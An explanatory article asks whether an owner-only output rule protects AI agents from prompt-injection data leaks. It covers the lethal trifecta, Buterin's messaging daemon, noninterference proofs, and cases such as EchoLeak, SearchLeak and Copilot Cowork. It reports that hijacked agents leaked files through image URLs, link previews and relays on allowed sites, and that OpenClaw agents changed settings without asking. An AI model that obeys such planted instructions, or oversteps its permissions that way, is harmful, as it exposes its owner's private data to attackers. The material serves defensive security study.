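# Can restricting an AI agent's output to its owner prevent prompt injection leaks?

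## Prompt injection and the owner-only rule

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files, searching the web or sending email. Many people now give agents access to their private messages and documents, since an agent can't do much to manage an inbox it can't see. The same agents also read text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it. The model may follow those instructions as if they came from the agent's owner, the person it works for and whose data it holds. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and attackers often use it to make an agent leak the owner's data.

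One proposed defence is the owner-only rule, under which an agent may send output freely to its owner but needs the owner's approval to send it to anyone else. The rule is designed on the assumption that some malicious instructions will work. It is meant to leave a hijacked agent with no way to deliver what it has read, without relying on anyone detecting those instructions.

### How an agent works

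A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model the owner's request and a list of tools, such as one for reading mail and another for sending it, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. The model then produces either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far, and gives the whole text back to the model for another turn. A long task can take hundreds of turns. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, dates the general move from chatbots to such agents to around the start of 2026.

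In this arrangement, the model has no direct access to the network or the disk. It can only output tool calls, which the surrounding program can refuse, alter, or hold until a person has reviewed them. A developer can enforce something like the owner-only rule in that program.

A model receives the owner's request, the developer's instructions and the body of an email as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that the problem arises because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source. A developer can mark the untrusted text and tell the model not to obey any instructions inside it, but the markers and the warning are also just tokens in the same sequence.

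Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that insert visitors' text directly into database commands. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL, a database language, could get the database to run it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace both attacks to the same fault, a channel that carries commands and data with no boundary between them. Database programmers now prevent SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before inserting the visitor's text, so the database cannot read that text as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets software tell code from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty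 and colleagues conclude that developers have to enforce the separation between commands and data outside the model.

### Indirect injection and the harm it does

In a direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the conversation, while in an indirect injection the agent picks them up from material it encounters as it works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in indirect attacks, list emails, documents and code repositories as typical carriers. Buterin included one in his own post as a joke, instructing any language model reading the page to find the reader's cryptocurrency wallets and empty them. Indirect attacks appear harder to resist. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in the company's tests and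 on an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests differ in more than the route of attack, so the comparison is only rough.

The running example from here on is an agent that can read its owner's email and a file of personal notes, which include a bank account number. Each morning the owner asks for a summary of the new mail. One morning the inbox contains a message from an attacker. It looks like a delivery notice, but it also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to look up the owner's account number and email it to the attacker's address. When the agent calls its mail-reading tool, the program adds all the new messages, including the attacker's, to the model's input. If the model follows the planted instruction, it looks up the notes and then outputs a call to the mail-sending tool with the attacker's address and the account number filled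 in, and the program runs that call like any other.

This is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not allowed to have it, and it is one of several harms the same email could do. Willison gives the example of a message with instructions for an assistant to forward the owner's password reset emails to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. The owner never wanted the deletion either, even though it leaks no data. If an agent had access to a bank or a company database, an injected instruction could make it transfer money or delete a record.

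The attacker could also target the summary itself. Suppose the planted text tells the model to report that the bank has frozen the account and that the owner must ring a certain number at once. The agent does its job by writing to its owner, and the harm comes from what the owner believes and does next. A misleading report can also hide another attack. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a competition with help from AI companies and government institutes, in which entrants tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Its *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that entrants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model.

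The owner-only rule mainly protects confidentiality, which concerns who may learn a piece of data, so it addresses leaks. Unwanted actions and misleading reports are failures of integrity, which concerns who may have influenced the data. The rule does stop some unwanted actions, such as sending scam messages to the owner's friends, because those messages are also output to other people. But it doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file, or prevent an attacker's email from influencing the summary the owner reads.

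Training models to ignore planted instructions has made attacks much harder. Willison (2026) describes an email-reading assistant, much like the one in the example, that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts. Willison still advises against relying on such a model where an attack could do irreversible damage, and recent measurements support this advice. In the November 2026 results of PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built on office tasks, attacks on Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10.0% of cases (±4.2 percentage points). Attacks on the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, succeeded in 2.4%. These rates depend as much on the attacker as on the model. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 10.0% of PromptArmor's cases, yet The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic had recorded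 no successful attack on it in 129 browser scenarios, and that a test by Gray Swan found a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. OpenAI found that its automated attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the older Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. More training does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. An attacker can send as many emails as they like, and needs only one success to get an account number.

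### The lethal trifecta

If some injections will get through, the next best defense is to limit the harm a hijacked agent can do. According to Willison, an agent is in danger of leaking data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker may have created), and the ability to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

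The theft in the example fails if the agent lacks any one of these. Without access to the notes, the agent can still be hijacked, but it has no account number to leak. Without access to the email, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If the agent can read both but cannot send anything out, the model may follow the attacker's instructions exactly, but the account number will not reach the attacker.

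The combination is common. Willison lists successful attacks of this type between April 2023 and June 2025 on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot and about a dozen other products. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the external communication that let the data out and leaving the rest alone. This fix is harder for people who assemble an agent from parts, because no single company sees the whole agent. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied the full trifecta on its own: it could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

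For a personal assistant, the first two parts are very hard to give up, because an agent that handles someone's email has to see private data and read what strangers send. The owner-only rule therefore restricts the third part, external communication. An agent has to report to someone to be useful, so the rule still allows output to the owner, who already has a right to the data. If the morning summary includes the account number, for example, the owner learns nothing new.

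How much this achieves depends on how strictly one reads "nobody else". Willison counts any web request a tool makes as external communication, whether it fetches data from another service or loads an image. He also counts a link that the agent offers for the owner to click. Each of these can carry stolen data to a server in the web address. A rule that stops the agent from emailing strangers but lets it open any web page therefore leaves the third part of the trifecta in place.

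### Buterin's messaging daemon

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a working version of the rule for messages and described it in his April 2026 post. His daemon, a program that runs in the background, collects his email and his messages from the encrypted chat service Signal in one database on his own computer. Without his approval, an agent can use the daemon only to read messages and to send messages to Buterin himself. If the agent tries to write to anyone else, the daemon shows him the message in a confirmation window and sends it only if he approves.

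*messaging-daemon*, which Buterin published on GitHub as vbuterin, uses two ports to keep the agent from approving its own messages. Ports are numbered entrances through which programs on a computer reach one another. The daemon receives requests to read and send messages on port 6000 and serves the confirmation page on port 7000. Buterin recommends running the agent inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and ports a program can reach, and giving that sandbox access to port 6000 but not to port 7000. A hijacked agent can then repeatedly request a message to the attacker, but it cannot approve one.

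Security engineers have long held that a checkpoint of this kind, which they call a reference monitor, must meet three conditions. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise them, it must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. The separate port helps meet the second condition, and a check on the recipient's address is simple enough to meet the third. The first depends on the rest of the set-up. If the sandbox also contained the password to the email account, the agent could log in directly and skip the daemon. Buterin quotes critics who found that agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could change critical settings and even add new communication channels without asking a human.

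Buterin chose this design because malicious text in an incoming message could take over the model and make it send scams to his contacts from his accounts or send out his private information. When he tested the confirmation step with a scam email, the model recognised the scam both times. It refused outright the first time, and the second time it advised him to reconsider. He kept the human confirmation step anyway because later attacks may be more sophisticated.

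This applies a more general idea, that risky actions should need the agreement of both the human and the model. Buterin hopes that the two fail in different ways. If a scam fooled the model one time in ten and the owner one time in ten, independently, it would fool both only one time in a hundred. But independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker who controls the model can also influence how the agent presents the request to the owner.

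He would apply the same scheme to an agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, except that he thinks it reasonable to let the agent send up to $100 a day without confirmation, because the aim is to avoid large losses. He adds that the wallet software should also limit the number of transactions, their amounts and the data attached to them, since an agent could use payments on a public ledger to leak private information.

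The daemon controls only email and Signal. Buterin's agent can also search the web, and he lists search queries among the ways private data can leak. As a possible extension, he suggests a stricter version in which only models without internet access may see private messages. He also warns readers that the set-up is a starting point and that they should not assume it is secure. The daemon is therefore one component of an owner-only agent, which would have to restrict every other tool in the same way.

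Suppose that it does, and return to the morning summary. The attacker's email arrives, the model follows its instructions, and the agent asks to send the account number to the attacker's address. The daemon holds the message, and the owner sees an unfamiliar recipient and declines. Only the summary leaves the agent without approval, and it goes to the owner. The attacker has learned nothing about the account number only if everything they can observe would have been the same had the number been different. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, and it is a stronger claim than that no message containing the number reached the attacker.

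## What noninterference proves about an owner-only agent

An agent can leak a secret without sending it. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the attacker a blank email only if the owner's bank balance is above $10,000. A filter that searches outgoing mail for private data would find nothing, but the attacker would still learn something about the balance from whether the email arrived. Noninterference rules out leaks like this because it covers everything the attacker can observe.

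Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, mainly for military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. They began by labelling data according to who may learn it.

### Labels and their ordering

Most computer systems control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. If Alice may read a file and a program she runs copies it to a folder that Bob can open, Bob gets the contents without permission to read the original. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) addressed this gap by giving every file, variable and user a security class, or label, and specifying which labels information may flow between. Denning counts any effect of one piece of data on the value of another as a flow, so adding a secret figure to a total is a flow, just as copying the figure is.

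The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret, and lets information flow from public to secret but not back. For agents, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a richer kind of label, the set of people who may read the data. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. A text that draws on both may go only to Ben and Carla, because Ann could learn something from it about the second document and Dev something about the first. The label of the combined text is the intersection of the two sets:

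{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Data may go to a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who reads the channel is in the data's label. This rule orders the labels, with smaller sets of readers higher up because they are more restrictive, and data may only move upwards. The order is partial, so some labels cannot be compared. For example, neither {Ann, Ben} nor {Ben, Carla} contains the other, so data may not flow between them in either direction.

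Denning calls the resulting structure a lattice and argues that any consistent scheme of labels will have it. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, a rule against copying *a* straight to *c* would achieve nothing, so the direct copy must be allowed too. Any two labels must also have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When labels are sets of permitted readers, this is their intersection. A system can then check each operation separately, because if every step follows the order, so does any sequence of steps.

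In the running example, the notes with the account number have the label {owner}. The attacker's email has the label {owner, attacker}, since the attacker already knows its contents. If the inbox also contains a message from a friend, its label is {owner, friend}. A summary that draws on all three has the label {owner}, the intersection of the three sets, because one private note is enough to exclude everyone else. The owner may read everything in their own mailbox and notes, so the owner is in every intersection and is a safe recipient for the agent's output. This would not be true of an office assistant that could search salary records its user had no right to see.

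Denning also describes a simple way to enforce such an order, which two systems of the 1970s used. Each running program gets one fixed label. It may read only data whose label can flow to its own, and write only to places its own label can flow to. Whatever the program computes, anything it passes on has followed an allowed flow from the source to the program and another from the program to the destination, so no forbidden flow can occur. An owner-only agent is a program of this kind with the label {owner}. Nobody has to work out which parts of its input influenced which parts of its output, which nobody can do precisely for a language model.

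### Goguen and Meseguer's definition

Labels specify which flows a designer wants to allow, but the designer also needs a way to test whether a given machine respects them. According to Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, most early definitions described security through the mechanism meant to provide it, such as rules about which files a program may open. Obviously insecure systems that followed those rules were easy to build. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined security by what users see.

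They model a computer as an abstract machine with users, states, commands and outputs. When a user gives a command, the machine moves from one state to another, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. To find out whether one group of users, G, affects another group, H, take any sequence of commands from all the users and note what a member of H sees at the end. Then delete every command that came from G, run the machine again from the same starting state, and note what that member sees this time. G is noninterfering with H if the two outputs are equal for every possible sequence and every member of H. In symbols, with w for the sequence and w − G for the same sequence without G's commands,

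out(w, h) = out(w − G, h) for every w and every h in H.

The definition covers one direction at a time, so G may have no effect on what H sees even though H affects what G sees. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it interferes with nobody outside it, and "isolated" if, in addition, nobody outside interferes with it. Military secrecy requires only invisibility. People at lower levels can affect what someone with a Top Secret clearance sees, because that person may read Secret and unclassified files, but nothing that person does may affect what people at lower levels see. An owner-only agent aims to make its owner invisible to the attacker. It does not isolate the owner, who still wants to know what strangers have written.

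Deleting commands doesn't work well as a test when the secret is an account number that was already in a file before anyone gave a command. Later definitions usually compare two runs with different secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states the condition that any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the observer. For an agent, the secrets are the owner's data and the observer is the attacker, who also chooses the untrusted text that the agent reads.

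### Why the attacker learns nothing

Let u be the attacker's text and s the owner's secrets. Let A(u, s) be everything the attacker sees as a result of the run, and O(u, s) everything the owner sees. The owner's request stays the same throughout. Confidentiality then requires that

A(u, s) = A(u, s') for every u, s and s'.

The equation has to hold for every u, not just for ordinary emails and the attacks tried so far, because the attacker picks the text and may know exactly how the agent works.

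Now take an agent whose surrounding program delivers every output to the owner, and assume for the moment that the attacker sees only what the program delivers to them. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any text u and any two values of the secrets, s and s'.
2. Run the agent with u and s. The model may output anything at all, including a request to send s to the attacker, but the program delivers nothing to the attacker. So A(u, s) is empty.
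3. Run the agent with u and s'. The model may behave quite differently this time, but the program again delivers nothing to the attacker. So A(u, s') is empty too.
4. The two are therefore equal. Nothing in the argument depended on which u, s and s' were chosen, so the equation holds for all of them.

Suppose the owner's account number ends in 4417 in one run and 9052 in another, and the inbox contains the same fake delivery notice both times. In the first run, the model follows the notice's hidden instruction, looks up the number and generates a request to email it to the attacker. The daemon shows the request to the owner, who declines. In the second run, the model identifies the notice as fake and warns the owner in the summary. The owner sees different output in each run, but the attacker receives nothing in either, so they cannot tell whether the number ends in 4417 or 9052.

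The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds whether the model resists every injection, obeys every injection, or was written by the attacker. Repeated attempts don't help the attacker, because a thousand emails are just a longer u. An attacker would normally improve an attack by watching how the agent responds, but here the attacker sees no responses.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. This does not affect the result. The attacker's view is empty whatever the random choices turn out to be, so the probability of each possible view is also the same for s and s'. (*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this probabilistic kind of noninterference for a whole programming language for agents.)

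Every output the agent can produce matters, including those its task never calls for. Dongol illustrates this with an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. No step of that task sends anything to anyone else. But the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number at the end. If the model follows this instruction, A(u, s) contains the number, and the equation fails. Without the fetching tool, the equation holds for every email the attacker could write. Developers can easily overlook such outputs. For instance, a calendar tool that accepts an invitation also sends a reply to the organiser.

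Dongol considers noninterference too strong a requirement for useful agents in general. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability reveals private data to whoever asks, as the user intends. Dongol therefore proposes relative security, which counts only the leaks that an injection adds. Costa and colleagues also reject noninterference as too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid an agent to write anywhere public once it had read anything secret. The owner-only agent works under that restriction, so it can tell its owner about a meeting request but cannot answer the request on its own.

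### Why the attacker still influences the owner

Costa and colleagues track integrity by labeling each item of data with the set of people who could have written it. When an agent combines two items, the result's label includes the writers of both, because any of them may have affected it. The notes are labeled {owner} and the malicious email is labeled {attacker}, so a summary that draws on both is labeled {owner, attacker}, which makes it as untrustworthy as the email even though it is still as private as the notes.

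In terms of the two functions, full integrity would require that

O(u, s) = O(u', s) for every u, u' and s.

In words, the owner would see the same thing whatever the attacker wrote. Suppose two more runs have the same account number, but a stranger writes that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday in the first run and on Thursday in the second. The owner has asked for a summary of the new mail, so an accurate summary includes the day. If the two summaries were identical, at least one would be wrong or leave out the day.

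The same argument applies to any agent that reports on untrusted text. There will be two texts that call for different reports, and an agent that reports correctly on both violates the equation. A better model would not help, because it would also report correctly. To satisfy the equation, an agent would have to keep strangers' text from affecting anything the owner reads, even the number of new messages. Confidentiality doesn't conflict with the agent's job in this way because it restricts only A, so the summary can depend freely on the owner's secrets.

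A failure of integrity in this sense is not always harmful. The summary changed harmlessly because of what the attacker wrote when Tuesday became Thursday. It would also change if the white text in the delivery notice made the model add a false claim that the bank has frozen the owner's account. Noninterference does not distinguish a true report of a stranger's message from a lie that the stranger planted. A useful standard for integrity would have to be weaker. For example, it might allow the attacker's email to affect only the lines of the summary that describe that email.

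Designers of military computers ran into the same asymmetry. Many of their systems followed the Bell–LaPadula model, under which a program may read data at or below its own level of secrecy and write only at or above it. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes how Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, placed a virus at the unclassified level of such a system in 1984, and it spread rapidly through every level. The virus could spread without a bug in the software because the rules were meant to let information flow upwards. The rules stopped secrets from flowing down, but a virus can do plenty of damage without sending any data down.

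### The four assumptions

So far, A(u, s) has contained only what the agent's program delivers to the attacker. Goguen and Meseguer make a similar simplification. They assume that the output function covers everything the system gives its users, and they acknowledge that users may get information in other ways, which they do not try to describe. For a real agent, A has to include whatever the attacker can observe by any route. It is constant only under four assumptions:

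1. The owner's display sends nothing out. The program that shows the summary must not contact an outside server in order to do so. Otherwise, an image in the summary could carry data out in its web address.

2. The agent's reads are invisible to the attacker. A request for a web page is also a message to whoever runs the site. Costa and colleagues note that even a search of the public web can have effects that outsiders observe, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics. Reading a file on the owner's own disk normally has no such effect.

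3. Timing and failures are invisible to the attacker. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, points out that abstract machines of this kind change state instantaneously, which hides anything an observer could learn from how long a step takes. Denning's model likewise leaves out covert channels, which carry signals through something not meant for messages, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer.

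4. The owner passes nothing on. If the owner copies the account number from the summary into a reply to the attacker, the attacker learns it even though the agent kept to the rule. The same is true if the owner approves a message that contains it.

An agent's security can depend on the third assumption. Dongol defines three attackers. The first sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it. The second also sees when each step happens. The third sees all of this and which requests the agent's program refuses, perhaps through an error message. Dongol proves that some agents are secure against the first attacker but not the second. The four-step proof covers only an attacker who sees messages. A claim that an agent "satisfies noninterference" therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker can observe.

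A developer can test the first three assumptions and largely enforce them in software. The fourth depends on a person. Because integrity fails, the attacker's text influences the summary, which influences the owner, who is free to write to anyone. Information can therefore still reach the attacker through the owner without any step breaking the owner-only rule.

Rushby describes military systems with a "downgrader", a trusted component that may pass Top Secret information to a lower level when the information may not flow there directly. An owner who approves outgoing messages plays the same role. The proof guarantees that nothing bypasses the owner, but it doesn't limit what the owner lets through. It also can't rule out carelessness. Landwehr observes that a computer can prevent a reader from forwarding a classified document, but the reader can still copy it out by hand or repeat it aloud.

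### System high mode

Treating everything an agent produces as private to its owner resembles an old military practice called system high mode. Early computers were so expensive that few organisations could afford a separate one for each level of secrecy, so some let only people cleared for the most secret data on a machine use it. These users might not need to see every file, but they were cleared to see all of them. Operators treated everything the machine produced, even a canteen menu, as being at that highest level until a person had reviewed it.

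The alternative was multilevel mode, in which people with different clearances shared a machine that had to keep their data apart. Cryptosmith explains that ordinary access controls could not do this safely because of Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden function their users don't know about. For example, a word processor could secretly copy a Top Secret user's files to a place where the program's author could read them. Stopping such programs took special mechanisms and extensive proof and testing. In one project, high assurance added an estimated 26% to development hours. Even then, developers found it almost impossible to remove every covert channel. System high mode avoided most of this work because it did not rely on the machine to distinguish secret data from harmless data.

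A hijacked model is much like the Trojan horse. Once it has read the notes, any message it writes could contain the account number in disguised form, so the owner-only rule treats every message as if it did.

The drawback is that harmless output is restricted too. Landwehr describes this problem in ADEPT-50, a system the Pentagon used in the late 1960s. It gave each new file the highest level of any file the user had opened since logging in, and that level could not fall until the session ended, so files were often classified higher than their contents warranted. Landwehr warns that people who routinely overclassify data will also routinely downgrade it, which makes mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to spot. An owner-only agent creates the same pressure, because a note telling a friend "see you at six" needs approval just as a message with the account number does. An owner who approves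 twenty such notes a day may stop reading them closely. Costa and colleagues list this confirmation fatigue among the weaknesses of relying on human approval.

System high mode also came with rules for the people and equipment around the computer. The official US definition, reproduced in NIST's *system high mode*, covers everyone with direct or indirect access, including through a peripheral or a remote terminal. They must all have clearance for all the information in the system and a signed nondisclosure agreement for it. *Hardware Protection*, a US Navy training text, adds that every connected device and terminal needs the protection required for the most highly classified material then in the system. The proof for an owner-only agent assumes what these rules required, at least for the display and the person reading it. The owner of a personal agent has signed no such agreement, and probably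 reads the morning summary on a phone, in an app that loads content from the internet all day.

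## Leaks when the owner's screen or inbox loads remote content

The proof that an owner-only agent leaks nothing assumes that the owner's display sends nothing out, but many displays do. A formatted email or chat message often contains the web addresses of its images rather than the images themselves. The program that shows the message then requests each image from the server at that address, and whoever runs the server sees the request.

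OpenAI, in *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), notes that such a request gives the site the whole address, and that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. Suppose the white text in the delivery notice tells the agent to end the morning summary with an image whose address is the name of the attacker's site followed by the owner's account number. The agent sends the summary to the owner, as the rule allows. When the owner opens it, the mail program requests the image, and the account number appears in the attacker's log. This works even if there is no image at that address, though the owner may then see a broken-image icon.

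In terms of the proof, let D(o) be everything that reaches the attacker because the display showed the output o. The attacker's view A(u, s) is no longer empty, since it now includes D(O(u, s)). Confidentiality therefore requires that

D(O(u, s)) = D(O(u, s')) for every u, s and s'.

The summary O may depend on the owner's secrets, and a hijacked model can write whatever the attacker asks for, so the equation is guaranteed to hold only if D is the same for every output. In practice, this means the display must not request any remote content. If D can take k values that the attacker can tell apart, one message can leak up to log₂ k bits. With ordinary web images, k is enormous because an image's address can hold hundreds of characters.

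### Leaks with and without a click

Unlike an image, a link normally triggers no request until the owner clicks it. The words "track your parcel" could hide an address that contains the account number. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. An owner who clicks such a link unknowingly passes on data, so the leak also violates the proof's fourth assumption.

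Many chat apps automatically fetch the page behind a link to show a title and thumbnail. PromptArmor points out in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that this preview makes the same kind of request as a click, so the data leaves as soon as the agent's reply arrives. OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. The request can also come from the chat company's servers, so a firewall on the owner's computer may not stop it. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns off previews in Telegram, and Willison (2024) describes a similar option for programs that post to Slack.

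### Copilot Cowork

The most direct test of the owner-only rule so far involved Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that works across a user's email, files and Teams chats with that user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026, PromptArmor reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the person using the agent, and that users had no setting to change this. Buterin's messaging daemon also sends messages to its owner without asking.

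PromptArmor's attack began with a skill, a file of instructions an agent follows to do a particular kind of task. People often download skills written by strangers, and Microsoft does not validate custom ones. The test skill had 81 lines, five of them malicious. The user uploaded it and asked Cowork to review what they had worked on that week. The malicious lines described an outside service that the agent could use to add document previews to the review. To add them, the agent got a download link for each of the user's recent files and put those links in the addresses of images on the attacker's site. It then posted the review to the user in Teams.

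The download links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and these requests sent the links to the attacker. A web address can hold a link to a document that is too long to fit in the address itself. The files in the demonstration contained financial and personal data.

The user approved nothing and had little chance of noticing the leak. Cowork's activity log recorded that the agent had posted to Teams but did not show the message, even when the user clicked on the entry.

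The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor first used Cowork's automatic setting, which switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then confirmed that the same five lines worked on Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, leaked more because it searched more thoroughly and included every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about once in twenty. The instructions also came from a skill file, which an agent has more reason to obey than a stranger's email. PromptArmor states that the attack does not depend on the source of the injection, but it reports a success count only for the skill. The success rate matters less for judging the owner-only rule, though, because the rule is supposed to prevent leaks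 even if the model obeys every injection. Here the files leaked although the agent had written only to its owner.

PromptArmor presented the problem as a risk of the system's design rather than a specific bug. Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly. PromptArmor reports in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* that in August 2026 Microsoft mitigated a different flaw, which had let code in Cowork's sandbox contact outside servers.

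PromptArmor advised administrators to reduce the number of files each user can access, and described a setting that blocks downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The setting prevents the agent from obtaining download links, but it also prevents users from printing files or opening them in Microsoft's desktop programs. It doesn't block images, so an agent could still put an account number in an image's address.

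### Filters that failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security researchers have known about image leaks since the first chatbots with web access. Johann Rehberger reported them to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by generally preventing Bing Chat from loading images, according to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot had to get past defences designed to stop such leaks.

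The best-known example is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker had to get the data out through its replies to the user. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something confidential, it retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions.

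The attack defeated three defences. The first was a classifier that looked for planted instructions, but the email worded them like a normal request to a human reader. The second was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It missed links written in one notation of Markdown, the simple code that chat programs turn into formatting, so data could leak if the user clicked such a link. The researchers then used the same notation for an image, which needed no click. The third defence, Microsoft's list of allowed sites, stopped the browser from loading the image from the attacker's site. But the list included a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's site.

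Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and knew of no attacks on customers. Fortune (2025) reports that the repair took five months. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May.

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a leak from Microsoft's Copilot in which the filter ran too late. The user had to click a link to Microsoft's own site, which started a Copilot search containing the attacker's instructions. The leak required no further clicks. Copilot converted image code in its answer to harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the conversion. That request went to Bing, another allowed site, whose servers then sent a request to the attacker's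 address.

Microsoft patched SearchLeak, but Simonovich's *ReLeak* (3 December 2026) described three more ways to leak data from the same product without a click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks used an image address, code and a link to a saved file. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image attack again went through Bing.

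### Plain text and blocked images

One fix is to display the agent's output as plain text. An image's address then appears as text, the program requests nothing, and D is empty for every output. The program that displays the output has to enforce this. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past filters that cleaned Copilot's answers but left the display able to load images. Varonis recommends cleaning output as it is displayed, not afterwards.

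Plain text can still leak data, because many mail and chat programs turn any web address they find into a link, and some then fetch a preview. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from rendering links at all. An owner could still copy an address into a browser, but that takes more effort than clicking a link.

Blocking remote content is less drastic, because the program leaves out only what it would have to fetch. The owner still sees headings, tables and any pictures stored inside the message. Many mail programs have this setting, usually with a button to load the images anyway. An owner who presses it approves requests to remote servers without seeing what data they contain.

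Such a setting also covers only one program on one device, so a summary that is safe on the owner's laptop may leak data when the owner opens it on a phone. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's first protection against image leaks, added in December 2023, was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

### Lists of allowed sites

A developer can allow images from certain sites only. Web pages do this with a content security policy, which lists the sources the browser may load each kind of content from. The policy doesn't control what an allowed site does after receiving a request. If that site fetches other addresses on request, as Teams and Bing did, it can relay the data to the attacker.

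An allowed site can also store the data where the attacker can read it. Willison describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program that allowed images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which can save data sent to them in a web address. A planted email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of private emails to the attacker's form. Salesforce's list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it and received customer data on their own server. OpenAI says many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another site, so checking only the first site can miss the real destination.

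Allowing a site is therefore safe only while nothing on it can pass an address, or data taken from that address, to an attacker. A small server that the developer controls and that holds a fixed set of pictures could meet this condition, but a large company's main domain, which hosts hundreds of services, probably could not.

### Checks on whole addresses

OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. Its crawler, a program that collects public web pages, has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen it. An address with the owner's account number at the end would fail this test unless somebody had already published it. When an address fails, the agent must try another site, or the user gets a warning that the link may share information from the conversation.

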